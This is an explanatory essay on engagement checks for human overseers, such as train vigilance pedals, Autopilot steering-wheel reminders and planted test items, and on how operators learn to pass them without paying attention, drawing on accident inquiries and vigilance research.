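# Engagement checks and how overseers learn to satisfy them without paying attention

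## What an engagement check measures

An engagement check is a device or procedure meant to confirm that a person supervising an automated system is paying attention to it. A car with partial automation, for example, steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road. From time to time the car shows a reminder, which disappears when a sensor detects that the driver has nudged the steering wheel. Train drivers, airport X-ray screeners, workers who label AI training data, and programmers who approve an AI agent's actions face similar checks. They are overseers, people whose job is to watch a system or judge its output and to step in when something is wrong.

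When a driver nudges the steering wheel after a reminder, the sensor records torque, a measurable proxy for attention. The nudge is evidence about whether somebody is in the seat, whether that person responded to the reminder, and whether they would notice if the car began to drift toward a barrier. The last of these is what matters for safety. A driver who reads messages with one hand on the wheel can answer every reminder and still look up too late. The check also fails a driver who has both hands in her lap but is watching the road and would see the barrier at once.

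Psychologists have the same difficulty in the laboratory. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. They treat it as a hidden state that researchers infer from behavior but cannot equate with any particular behavior. Even the number of targets a person detects is a proxy for vigilance, though a much closer one than turning a steering wheel.

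Two kinds of check differ mainly in how close the proxy is to the job. An overseer passes a response check by making a set response, such as pressing a button, that is separate from the oversight task. A performance check requires the overseer to do the oversight task itself correctly on an item whose answer is already known. This is usually a planted item, a test case slipped in among the real ones. For example, airport X-ray machines can project a fictional weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag and record whether the screener reports it (*Science & Security*, 2018, the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss firm that studies and sells screening tools).

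Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983), in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, made much the same distinction when they examined a German safety pedal that train drivers must release every half minute or so. They granted that the pedal confirms that a driver is present and ready for simple movements. But a real test of vigilance uses faint signals at random moments, while the pedal's signals come at a steady pace and end in a loud horn, which a driver can hear without sustained attention.

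The value of a pass as evidence of attention depends on the probability that an attentive overseer passes, divided by the probability that an inattentive one does. Suppose that attentive drivers answer a prompt 99 percent of the time and inattentive drivers 90 percent. The ratio is 1.1, so an employer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the driver was attentive should raise that to only about 52 percent after a pass. Now suppose that attentive overseers catch a planted fault 80 percent of the time and inattentive ones 20 percent. The ratio is 4, and a pass raises the estimate from 50 to 80 percent, even though attentive people fail this check far more often than they miss the prompt. In the driver example, a missed prompt lowers the estimate from 50 to about 9 percent, so a response check can be a decent detector of collapse or deep sleep even though passing it is very weak evidence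 of attention.

### Why attention fades when faults are rare

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, despite extensive training and every reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first results in 1948. *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* (Arrabito, Abel and Lam, 2007) describes his apparatus, a black pointer that moved around a white face one step each second. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to report it. These double jumps made up about one step in 150, with twelve in each half hour of a two-hour watch, at gaps of between 45 seconds and ten minutes.

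People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the vigilance decrement, in experiments that Shalev summarizes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Other participants waited for a telephone message while they watched. Waiting lowered their scores, but detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A third group watched a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. The experimenters had told them to be on high alert at that point and to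 expect more signals, but this had no effect. The telephone message also urged people to try harder, so the interruption probably helped more than the words did. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, interpret the results as showing that a salient interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to be attentive could not.

Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Many of them use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, which separates two reasons for missing a target. One is a loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that targets make and the average impression that non-targets make, measured in standard deviations, so a small d′ means that the two are hard to tell apart. The other reason is a stricter criterion,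 which means that the watcher sees as well as before but wants stronger evidence before reporting anything. A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms along with correct detections. In many experiments, however, false alarms are already so rare that they cannot fall much further, so a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. The watcher may also simply not be paying any attention for stretches of the watch.

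Klein and Feltmate report that McCarley and Yamani, in experiments published in 2021, found evidence for all three explanations. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger set of data, they found evidence for lapses rather than lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will prevail.

The difference between these causes matters to a designer of checks. A response check can expose a lapse of attention if the lapse lasts until the next prompt and is deep enough to stop a simple movement. It has no bearing on the overseer's criterion for reporting a problem. A driver whose car has handled every curve for a year may be wide awake, looking ahead and answering each reminder, and still be slow to believe that the car is making a mistake. The psychologist A. Craig, whose work Klein and Feltmate also review, proposed that such caution arises because watchers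 begin by overestimating how common targets are, then adjust their rate of reports to match what they meet. His reanalysis of 30 published studies supported this. On that view, people who oversee a reliable machine learn to expect no failures.

Planted items have the opposite effect. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which varied the share of targets between 2 and 36 percent, both correct detections and false alarms rose with the share. Arrabito and colleagues describe a sonar study in which injecting artificial targets into the display led operators to detect more targets and to detect them faster. A performance check can therefore produce some of the attention it measures. This is useful in practice, but a detection rate (the share of faults an overseer catches) from a period with many planted items may overstate how well the same overseer does in a period without them.

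The decrement is easy to exaggerate. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and called the curve "more presumed than established". With stationary signals he found a quick but small loss, essentially complete after 35 minutes. Moving signals gave larger losses, and he attributed the extra loss to tired eyes, an explanation that would also apply to Mackworth's pointer. CASRA had airport screeners judge simulated X-ray images for an hour without a break and saw no drop in detection. But those screeners knew they were taking part in a test and had to decide on each image within twelve seconds. The decrement is best established for work in which, unlike theirs, almost nothing happens and the worker has almost nothing to do.

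Most checks repeat, which creates another problem, habituation. This is the weakening of a person's reaction to a signal that is repeated without consequence. Habituation is a form of learning, so the standard definition, quoted in the review *Habituation to pain*, excludes reactions that weaken because of tired muscles or dulled senses. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes it as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli and cites evidence that it can be specific to the setting in which it took place. If this holds for alarms, an overseer who reacts to an alarm in training may still ignore it at work.

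Habituation can set in almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which visual processing of computer security warnings dropped dramatically at only the second exposure. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field study in which users' adherence to permission warnings fell substantially, but much less when the warnings kept changing in appearance. Mackworth's telephone call came once in two hours, so a reminder that comes every minute should not be expected to have the same effect.

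### Five ways to pass without attending

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes a worse measure once people have a reason to meet it for its own sake. In the arithmetic above, what changes is the probability that an inattentive overseer passes. It may be low on the first day and close to certain after a year. Overseers get there by five routes:

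- The response becomes automatic. German train drivers told Peter and colleagues that after several months the safety pedal was "second nature" to them.
- The overseer learns the schedule. Someone who knows that a prompt comes every two minutes can look up for it and then look away again.
- An object supplies the signal. Older trains had a dead-man's handle, which the driver had to hold down, and any sufficiently heavy object could do the holding.
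- The overseer recognizes the test items. A data labeler who has met a gold question (a planted item in labeling work) before can take care over that one and rush the rest.
- The overseer hands the task to someone or something else. A labeler can have a chatbot answer every question, the test questions included.

Weights and reflexes can satisfy response checks but not performance checks, since neither can spot a weapon in a suitcase. Only performance checks are vulnerable to an overseer recognizing the test. A predictable schedule undermines both kinds of check, and so does a willing substitute. If the substitute does the task well, though, the employer may still get a good detection rate but be mistaken about who is producing it.

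Mackworth's own clock test, a performance check, could also be passed without continuous watching. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* retells the story of Brian Shackel, a psychologist who took the test in 1952 over several nights without sleep. His scores never fell. Years later he explained that he had paced the room and counted the clicks. When the pointer was one space ahead of his count, he pressed the button, and because participants had 15 seconds to respond, he was usually in time. Counting was less tedious than watching and produced nearly the same responses. Whether that counts as failure depends on the purpose. His score was worthless as a measure of unbroken visual attention, but his method was a fairly good way to oversee a clock on which a fault can safely wait 15 seconds. A driver heading for a barrier has no such margin, so a check should allow no more time for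 a response than a real fault would.

Shackel acted deliberately, as does anyone who hangs a weight on a handle, but many of the other ways people satisfy a check without paying attention come from ordinary learning. Most of the train drivers Peter and colleagues observed had settled into a steady rhythm on the pedal, typically releasing it once every 10 to 20 seconds, and they kept it up even while concentrating on driving. They had done nothing dishonest. They had practiced the movement thousands of times until it became a habit, like changing gear. Labelers who recognize test items fall somewhere between the two, because they can't help remembering a question but can choose to be careless with the others.

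Deliberate evasion and habit need different remedies. An employer or manufacturer can counter deliberate evasion with inspections, penalties and sensors that are harder to fool. Penalties do little against a habit, and they may strengthen it. Peter and colleagues suspected that the horn and the threat of an emergency stop had conditioned the drivers' response because both are unpleasant. If they were right, a louder horn would make the reflex more dependable without making drivers pay more attention to the track.

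To counter habit, either the check or the work around it has to change. Breaks and feedback helped Mackworth's participants, and a changing appearance slowed habituation among the users Vance and colleagues studied. Unpredictable timing keeps overseers from relying on a schedule they have learned, but it can also make them worse at detecting real signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* explains that when events appear on a display at regular intervals, watchers can rest in between. In experiments by Scerbo and his colleagues, irregular intervals forced people to watch continuously, and they detected real signals less well.

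## Vigilance buttons and pedals in train cabs

The dead-man's handle or pedal, an early engagement check on railways, applies the brakes when the driver releases it. It stops a train whose driver has fallen out of the seat, but not always one whose driver has slumped forward. After a passenger train derailed at Waterfall, south of Sydney, in 2003, a public inquiry found that the state railway had ignored warnings about its pedals. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2004), at least three reports between 1992 and 1996 had called the pedal inadequate because the weight of an unconscious driver's leg could hold it down. In the 2016 Croydon tram accident, which killed seven people, the driver was still pressing his controller after he lost awareness, as Mok (2024) notes in *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*.

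The Waterfall reports recommended a second device, a button that the driver would have to press periodically, which a limp leg could not do. *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System* (Rohter and Jacobius, 1990) describes another remedy, an American device that restarted its timer at any touch from the driver. Crews could defeat it by rigging an occasional electrical short to the seat.

The SIFA, the German safety pedal that Peter and colleagues examined, requires the driver to keep the pedal, or one of several levers and buttons, pressed down and to release it periodically. If the driver holds it without a break, a lamp lights after 30 seconds, a horn also sounds after 32.5 seconds, and the train stops automatically after 35 seconds. A brief release at any point starts a new cycle, but a release of more than five seconds also triggers the emergency brake. The train therefore stops if someone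 leaves a weight on the pedal or if the driver collapses, whether he lands on the pedal or beside it.

However, a driver who releases the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds without waiting for the lamp, as most of the German drivers did, never sees a prompt. The device then measures only whether the driver keeps releasing the pedal.

### Working the pedal between phases of sleep

Peter and colleagues first noted that emergency stops caused by a missed pedal were extremely rare, even though drowsiness on long night runs seemed to be common. Some of the roughly 50 drivers they interviewed described colleagues who had closed their eyes, snored or let their heads drop but still worked the pedal a few times before the first horn. Most of the emergency stops happened during slow driving and shunting, when the driver had too much else to do. If these accounts are right, drivers triggered these stops more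 often because they were busy than because they were sleepy.

The researchers then looked for the same effect in controlled experiments. In one set, people drove cars at night on monotonous roads with a simulated SIFA while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded their brain activity. The EEG and the length of their blinks showed that they had become less alert, and their driving became markedly worse, but even people with no SIFA training operated it satisfactorily. This is the study's most direct evidence, because the researchers could see driving get worse while people kept passing the check.

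The main recordings took place in a dark, silent chamber. Participants first watched uneventful videos and tried to tell them apart, which settled them into the experiment and tired their attention. They then worked a real SIFA pedal with their eyes closed and nothing else to do. One participant's EEG contained long stretches of the slow waves that mark deep drowsiness and light sleep, but that participant kept releasing the pedal at intervals well below 20 seconds and received no warnings.

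The recordings also suggest how this is possible. Shortly before the foot moved, the slow waves gave way to the faster activity of a waking brain, which peaked several seconds after the release and then faded as the slow waves returned. The horn produced much the same pattern when it sounded after a sleeping participant missed the lamp. Peter and colleagues proposed that drivers learn to produce this brief arousal without the horn, in time with the cycle.

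On this account, the driver is awake when releasing the pedal. But the pedal checks alertness only at the moments when the driver has learned to wake up, so the driver may miss a signal that changes in the ten seconds between two releases.

The 1983 recordings were samples, and the researchers declined to draw general conclusions from them. The recordings show that a person can work the pedal between phases of sleep, but they give little indication of how often drivers do so at work, because nobody in the chamber was driving a train or watching a track.

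In a later laboratory experiment, twelve experienced train drivers all worked the device without major errors under extreme monotony, despite large drops in alertness. Another experiment compared twelve train drivers who knew the SIFA well with twelve truck drivers who did not. Nine of the train drivers reached light sleep at least once, against four of the truck drivers. Yet the train drivers set off significantly fewer horn warnings relative to how often they fell into light sleep, and the truck drivers made the only three errors that would have stopped a train. The groups were small, but the result is a problem for anyone who relies on such a device, because the practiced drivers passed its checks more reliably even though more of them reached light sleep.

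### Beresfield, 1997

On the morning of 23 October 1997 a loaded coal train ran into the back of another standing near Beresfield station in New South Wales. The driver and his assistant, called the observer, jumped from the cab before the impact and were seriously injured. The locomotive had a vigilance button at each man's seat. After 60 seconds without a press a light began to flash, 17 seconds later a bell rang, and after another 17 seconds the brakes came on. The official inquiry, the New South Wales Department of Transport's *Coal Train Collision, Beresfield NSW, 23 October 1997*, reconstructed the last two minutes from the locomotive's data recorder.

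| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:30:15 | The train passes a caution signal at 45 km/h |
| 6:30:54 | Someone presses a vigilance button |
| 6:31:20 | Someone presses a vigilance button again |
| 6:31:46 | The train passes a stop signal at 63 km/h |
| 6:32:02 | Emergency braking begins |
| 6:32:25 | The train hits the stationary train at 50 km/h |

The second press came only 26 seconds after the first, so the light cannot have been flashing. Whoever pressed the button did so unprompted, much as the German drivers released their pedal. Even if both men had lost consciousness just after the second press, the device could not have prevented the collision, because it would not have applied the brakes until 94 seconds after that press, which was 29 seconds after the impact.

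The investigators thought the driver had probably not been asleep, partly because he had waved back to the driver of a passing train a little earlier. They thought he was probably in a state they called Automatic Behaviour Syndrome, in which a tired person can do simple, familiar tasks but cannot respond quickly to anything critical. A sleep-research center's computer model gave both men a fatigue score of 83 to 84, above the recommended maximum of 80 for work like theirs. The two men also reported seeing only clear signals on the return journey until then, so they had little reason to expect a red one.

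The diagnosis is an inference, because neither man could remember the signals and the recorder did not show which of them had pressed the button. Failing to distinguish between them is a fault in the check itself, since the observer could press the button for the driver but could not drive the train from his seat.

Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000), in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, reviewed the device on similar locomotives after the accident. They concluded that crews can operate it largely without conscious attention. They overstated what the recorder shows when they wrote in their summary that the crew kept acknowledging the device until a collision was inevitable. The last press came before the stop signal, with about a kilometer still to run. The train needed an estimated 579 meters to stop, so even braking at the signal, 678 meters from the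 point of impact, would have been enough. The crew passed the check twice while they still had time to act on the caution signal they had missed.

On 24 December 2019, a freight driver died at Jumperkine, Western Australia, when his train hit the back of a stationary grain train. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Train collision highlights shared responsibility of train drivers and operators*, he had passed 33 green signals in a row over two hours, then a caution signal and a stop signal, and was almost certainly unaware of the last two. In a preliminary report, the bureau found that he had answered the vigilance alerts with the push button, the last of them about 21 seconds before the train passed the stop signal.

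Near Port Hedland on 2 March 2024, another Australian driver answered four audible alerts in six minutes while an iron ore train moved slowly toward the one in front. The driver was on a fourth consecutive night shift after poor sleep. According to the ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024), the driver acknowledged the alerts with no awareness or memory of doing so. Each acknowledgement held off the automatic brake. The train never exceeded 12 km/h and the driver was unhurt. The case shows that people can unknowingly respond even to a sound, as well as keep up a rhythm.

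A driver's response time may be a better measure of attention than whether the driver responds at all. Global Railway Review reported that the driver at Jumperkine responded to the alerts more slowly as the journey went on. A device that tracked the delay might have raised an alarm when one that recorded only passes could not. But slowness is an unreliable sign of inattention, because a driver who is not paying attention can also respond quickly. *Detecting cognitive underload in train driving* describes an experiment in which 15 train drivers took a long version of a test that requires a key press for almost every item and no press for a rare one. At times the drivers began responding automatically, and their responses then tended to be quicker.

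### Random prompts and driving controls

The Beresfield inquiry recommended that the device require specific responses at random times. Random timing prevents drivers from learning the schedule, as they also do with fixed reminders in cars. An Australian operator said it converted a class of locomotives to random intervals of up to 65 seconds to avoid a "muscle memory" approach to the button. The ATSB's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle* includes the operator's explanation and quotes an example from the Australian standard in which the first warning comes at a random point between 25 and 45 seconds after the last reset.

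If every press restarts the timer, a driver can defeat a random schedule as easily as a fixed one by making a habit of pressing the button every 20 seconds, before any prompt appears. The locomotives in the ATSB document guard against this by letting the driver use the button only once before the next warning. Together, random timing and this limit force the driver to wait for a prompt and notice it, but not to look at the track. The Port Hedland driver's four acknowledgements are a reason to doubt that noticing a prompt requires much attention.

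A check meant to measure drivers' attention also takes some of it away from driving, because they have to notice the prompt. The ATSB document began as a confidential complaint in July 2022 about the newly proposed timing. The complainant wrote that on long journeys the device could activate as often as every 25 seconds, and that drivers then had to look down to check that the flashing light was the vigilance light and not one of the many messages on their displays. While looking down, they might miss a signal or a person on the track.

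The operator replied that it had consulted staff, assessed the risks and followed the standard, and that the same timing was already in use on the same routes. Neither side offered figures on missed signals, so we can't tell from the exchange which timing is safer. Pedals, which the operator's suburban trains have, would let drivers acknowledge a warning while watching the track. But on freight locomotives, a driver might have to keep a leg in one position for up to 12 hours. Older German drivers had complained to Peter and colleagues that the pedal gave them back and leg pain.

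Many newer devices also restart the timer when the driver uses an ordinary control, such as the throttle, the brake or the horn. A reset is then at least evidence that someone is driving, and the driver is interrupted less often, which reduces the temptation to cheat. According to the background material in Rohter and Jacobius's report, crews will inevitably circumvent or disable a device that is a nuisance. Mok cites two coal train drivers in Australia's Hunter Valley who disabled theirs in 2013 and read a newspaper.

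Rohter and Jacobius tested one of these devices in a full-size locomotive simulator with 16 drivers from the Soo Line, an American freight railroad. Each driver made two runs with the device and two without it, and the simulator graded how well they handled the train and sounded the horn at crossings. The average score was 79.8 percent with the device and 80.5 percent without it. This is weaker evidence against the device than it looks, because drivers who had already worked or driven the simulator for at least four hours scored about the same as rested drivers (80.1 and 80.2 percent). Either the work had not tired them much or the scores did not reflect fatigue, so the device had little room to improve the scores. The drivers who had already worked or driven the simulator did set off more first-stage alarms than the rested drivers, but none of them let an alarm run on until the brakes applied.

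Letting the driving controls reset a vigilance device has a weakness, because a driver can also drive by habit. In May 2007 a New Zealand freight driver went through Seddon, where he should have stopped for permission to continue. He remembered nothing of the next 28 minutes, in which the train covered about 15 kilometers of steep and winding line, until a controller called him on the radio. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Report 07-108, express freight Train 720, track warrant overrun at Seddon* describes a device that would have stopped the train after about 70 seconds without a reset, but using the throttle, brake or whistle counted as a reset. His memory loss does not prove that he was inattentive throughout, and he may have handled the curves well, but he had missed a required stop and still reset the device often enough to keep the train moving. The same report mentions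 an American driver who could press and release a vigilance pedal in his sleep.

An attentive driver may have no reason to touch anything on a quiet stretch. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch points out in *Fatigue* that alarms based on inactivity assume an alert worker keeps moving, which may not be true in a train cab. The prompts therefore come most often when drivers have the least to do, which is also when they are most likely to respond by habit.

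The device in Rohter and Jacobius's test also allowed less time between resets as the train went faster. With a fixed interval, a fast train travels much farther between resets than a slow one. In 60 seconds, a train covers about 3.4 kilometers at 125 miles per hour, a typical speed for British intercity trains, but about 1.1 kilometers at 40 miles per hour. Shortening the interval as speed rises evens out the distance, but it prompts the driver more often on fast, open track.

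No practical interval would catch most microsleeps, which last only seconds. If a device prompts every 30 seconds and a driver sleeps for five, the prompt will arrive during the sleep about one time in six, and even then the driver may wake in time to answer it. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission once recommended that Tranz Rail, then the country's main rail company, change its device to protect better against microsleeps. The company accepted the recommendation, but the locomotive at Seddon still had a fixed cycle of about 70 seconds.

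### Current practice

*Vigilance Systems and Timing Cycles* (2025), the main current guidance for Australia and New Zealand, covers most of this. The code of practice, from the region's rail standards board, RISSB, lists "subconscious response to alerts" first among the devices' limitations. RISSB also warns that a train can travel a long way between prompts and that poorly designed timing can make drivers perform worse. It asks each operator to work out a timing cycle for its own routes and risks, then try it out and refine it. The devices remain useful for detecting a driver who has collapsed, and RISSB considers them effective at stopping trains.

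Researchers are looking for a replacement for vigilance buttons and pedals that can monitor drivers continuously. Cameras are the obvious candidate, but in a cab simulator, neither a fixed camera nor eye-tracking glasses gave reliable continuous data on drivers (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*).

The Beresfield investigators instead preferred a device that recognized caution and stop signals and braked the train unless the driver explicitly acknowledged them. The driver would then have to respond when a response mattered, rather than at an arbitrary moment. But if the device announced each signal with the same tone, a driver might learn to acknowledge the tone out of habit, without looking up. A stronger version would make the driver report which signal was showing.

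The investigators also pointed out that the crew had no system to warn them if they passed a stop signal or failed to acknowledge a caution signal, and that such a warning would almost certainly have prevented the accident. The line also had no system to brake a train automatically after it passed a stop signal. British main lines have automatic braking of this kind, and Mok describes vigilance devices there as a complement to it. The ATSB (2024) found that the line at Jumperkine had no such braking in 2019, 22 years after Beresfield. Safety there depended on a single driver seeing and obeying every signal in the early hours of the morning, with a push button to show that the driver was awake.

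## Steering-wheel sensors and timed reminders in cars

A car with partial automation checks its driver much as a locomotive with a vigilance button does. If the driver goes too long without nudging the steering wheel, the car displays a reminder, then adds sounds, and in some models finally slows down. Nudging the wheel is still a response check, even if it seems closer to real driving than pressing a button, because the driver doesn't need to turn the wheel while all is well.

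### What the wheel can detect

A torque sensor measures the turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel. A driver who holds the wheel lightly while the car steers applies almost no torque. So does a driver whose hands pull down equally on opposite sides, because the forces cancel. Both drivers may be watching the road and ready to steer, but the car will remind them to put their hands on the wheel.

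The sensor can also make the opposite mistake and register a hand when there is none. A knee pushing the bottom of the rim sideways turns the wheel as well as a hand does, and a weight hung on one side pulls on it steadily. Some sellers have offered weights for this purpose, and in 2018 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent one of them a cease-and-desist letter. Such a letter can take a product off the market, but drivers can still use their knees, or substitute other objects as train drivers did with the dead-man's handle.

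Torque also signals that the driver wants to take over. Tesla's partial automation system, Autopilot, resisted drivers who tried to steer and then switched off its automatic steering, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Rival systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. A Tesla driver's nudge therefore had to be firm enough to satisfy the check but gentle enough to leave automatic steering on. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA analyzed in detail, the driver seems to have switched off automatic steering without realizing it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of those, the crash came less than five seconds later. NHTSA blamed the combination of disengaged drivers and Autopilot's design. The design makes it possible to switch off automatic steering by accident when answering a reminder, but NHTSA did not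 count the crashes that began this way.

Some cars instead use capacitive sensing. An electrode in the steering wheel's rim detects the change in an electric field when something conductive, such as a hand, touches it or comes very close. A hand can pass this check without moving. A plastic weight will not pass and a clothed knee may not, but another conductive object can imitate a hand.

Capacitive sensing makes attentive drivers more likely to pass. It may do the same for inattentive ones, because a driver can rest one hand on the rim for an hour and read messages with the other without triggering a reminder. The check becomes less annoying and fairer to people who hold the wheel, but passing it is still evidence only of contact with the wheel.

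### A month with Autopilot

The best evidence on how drivers adapt to a torque check comes from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention. The researchers installed their own cameras and coded where the drivers looked, where their hands were and what else they were doing, from ten seconds before each series of alerts to ten seconds after it.

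Autopilot's alerts came in stages. At first, a small gray icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central touchscreen, with a flashing blue light and a message to apply slight turning force. This silent stage lasted up to about 15 seconds, long enough for a car at 65 miles per hour to travel more than 400 meters. Then the icon turned red, the light flashed faster, and a short tone sounded, followed by two tones. If the driver still did not respond, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. Autopilot sometimes skipped stages, and three alerts went straight from the silent icon to the lockout.

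The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. They ended 98 percent of the alerts during the silent first stage, after three seconds on average, and the other 72 escalated.

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
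| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The rates are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers. They are imprecise because there were so few drivers (the plausible range for escalated alerts in week 1 runs from 1.3 to 13.3). The changes from week 1 to week 4 are clearer. The rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26 percent, and the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64 percent.

Mueller and colleagues think the drivers had learned the timing of the sequence. They cite a 2019 study by Atwood, Guo and Blanco in which people developed an internal timer for such reminders after fairly brief exposure. They also cite their own survey research, in which regular users found the reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked measures such as lockouts. A driver who knows the sequence can therefore do something else until the blue light flashes, nudge the wheel, and return to the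 other activity. The new users' alerts fit this pattern, as their periods of disengagement became more frequent but shorter over the month.

Random timing, which some Australian locomotives use, would do little to prevent this. The Tesla drivers could wait for the prompt because the first stage carried no penalty and gave them several seconds to respond.

The drivers' behavior around the alerts also changed. Between week 1 and week 4, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points around first-stage alerts. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone, eating or talking to passengers, rose by 9 points. Drivers who took both hands off the wheel after an alert did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

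The study is good evidence that drivers let go of the wheel and took up other activities, but weaker evidence that they watched the road less. Glances away from both the road and the touchscreen rose by 9 points, but glances at the touchscreen fell by 8, so the share of time spent looking at the road around first-stage alerts can hardly have changed.

A more basic problem is that the researchers coded video only around alerts. If drivers who held the wheel learned to nudge it occasionally before a reminder appeared, their alerts would disappear from the data, and most of the remaining alerts would come from drivers with their hands off the wheel. Hands-off time around alerts would then rise even if nobody let go more often.

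The study's figures suggest that this happened but cannot explain everything. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of the alerts in week 1 and 43 percent in week 4. If these shares apply to the rates in the table, alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that began with both hands off rose from about 50 to 190. That rise is too large to come from the disappearance of other alerts, so drivers were letting go of the wheel more often or for longer.

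Drivers ended 95 percent of alerts in the first stage in week 1 and more than 99 percent in week 4. The average first-stage alert also became almost half a second shorter after the first week. A manufacturer who looked only at these figures would have seen improvement. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel when an alert began took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first and last weeks. The improvement probably came from practice at ending the alerts.

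In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that if reminders train drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds," drivers will do exactly that.

### Reminders for drivers who were already holding the wheel

Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel while using Autopilot. In 52 percent of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder appeared. The researchers counted any touch, so some of these hands were only resting on the rim, which still satisfied the wording of Tesla's rule. The sensor missed the hands because they were not turning the wheel.

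In the first week, when most drivers still kept a hand on the wheel, most of their reminders were false alarms, given while they were already holding it. Drivers could easily conclude that holding the wheel did not prevent reminders and that nudging it ended them, which may be one reason they stopped holding it. Mueller and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the fall from 80 to 43 percent. A capacitive rim would have avoided the problem.

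Drivers also had several ways to end an alert:

- In 63 percent of alerts they nudged the wheel with a hand.
- In 14 percent they turned one of the small scroll wheels on the steering wheel, which adjust the car's speed and following distance but can also control functions on the touchscreen.
- In 3 percent they nudged the wheel with another part of the body, such as a knee.
- In fewer than 1 percent they pressed the stalk for the turn signal or gear selector.

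The researchers could not tell for the remaining 19 percent. Using a knee was thus an uncommon way to satisfy the check, at least among people who knew that cameras were recording them. Nudging the wheel by hand was much more common, and it was not dishonest, since drivers were following the on-screen message.

The reminder also drew drivers' eyes off the road. They looked at the road and mirrors 77 percent of the time before a first-stage alert, 56 percent during it, and 74 percent afterward. Almost all of the lost time went to the touchscreen, where the share of glances rose from 12 to 32 percent. The Model 3 has no display behind the steering wheel, so drivers had to look toward the middle of the car to read the message. An Australian train driver described the same problem when he complained about looking down at a vigilance light.

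The alerts only slightly reduce the total time drivers spend looking at the road. A drop of 21 percentage points during a three-second alert means about two-thirds of a second less spent looking at the road. At 331 alerts per 1,000 miles, that adds up to less than four minutes in some 15 hours of highway driving. The timing is risky, though, because a driver who has just looked up from a phone needs those seconds to find out what the traffic is doing, and the reminder draws the driver's first glance to a screen.

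Whether an alert escalated also depended more clearly on drivers' hands than on their eyes. Mueller and colleagues found that escalation was less likely when drivers had spent more time with two hands on the wheel, and more likely when they had spent more time on activities unrelated to driving. The share of time they had spent looking at the road made no statistically significant difference. One would expect this pattern from a sensor that measures torque, but the analysis included only 30 escalated alerts, too few to rule out a moderate effect of gaze.

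### Did lockouts make drivers more attentive?

Mueller and colleagues expected few or no lockouts but recorded 16. One driver had 12 of them, another had two, and two more had one each. The other ten drivers had none.

The researchers argue that escalation and lockouts did change how drivers behaved. Lockouts became rarer each week, with only one in week 4. The driver with 12 lockouts also became quicker to respond once an alert reached the final stages. Three of the four drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, in some cases two seconds after losing it. Losing access evidently mattered to them, and the researchers infer that slowing the car might have less effect on some people if no lockout followed. They also point out that a lockout has no downside for people who use the system properly.

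This is a reasonable case for keeping lockouts, since they limit how long a driver can ignore the car. But it is weak evidence of deterrence, because most of the decline comes from one person. The study also had no comparison group without lockouts, so growing familiarity with the tones might have caused the same decline. The attempts to turn Autopilot back on are ambiguous too. Drivers can't learn much from a penalty they don't know has begun, and according to the study, some may have missed or misunderstood the message that Autopilot was unavailable.

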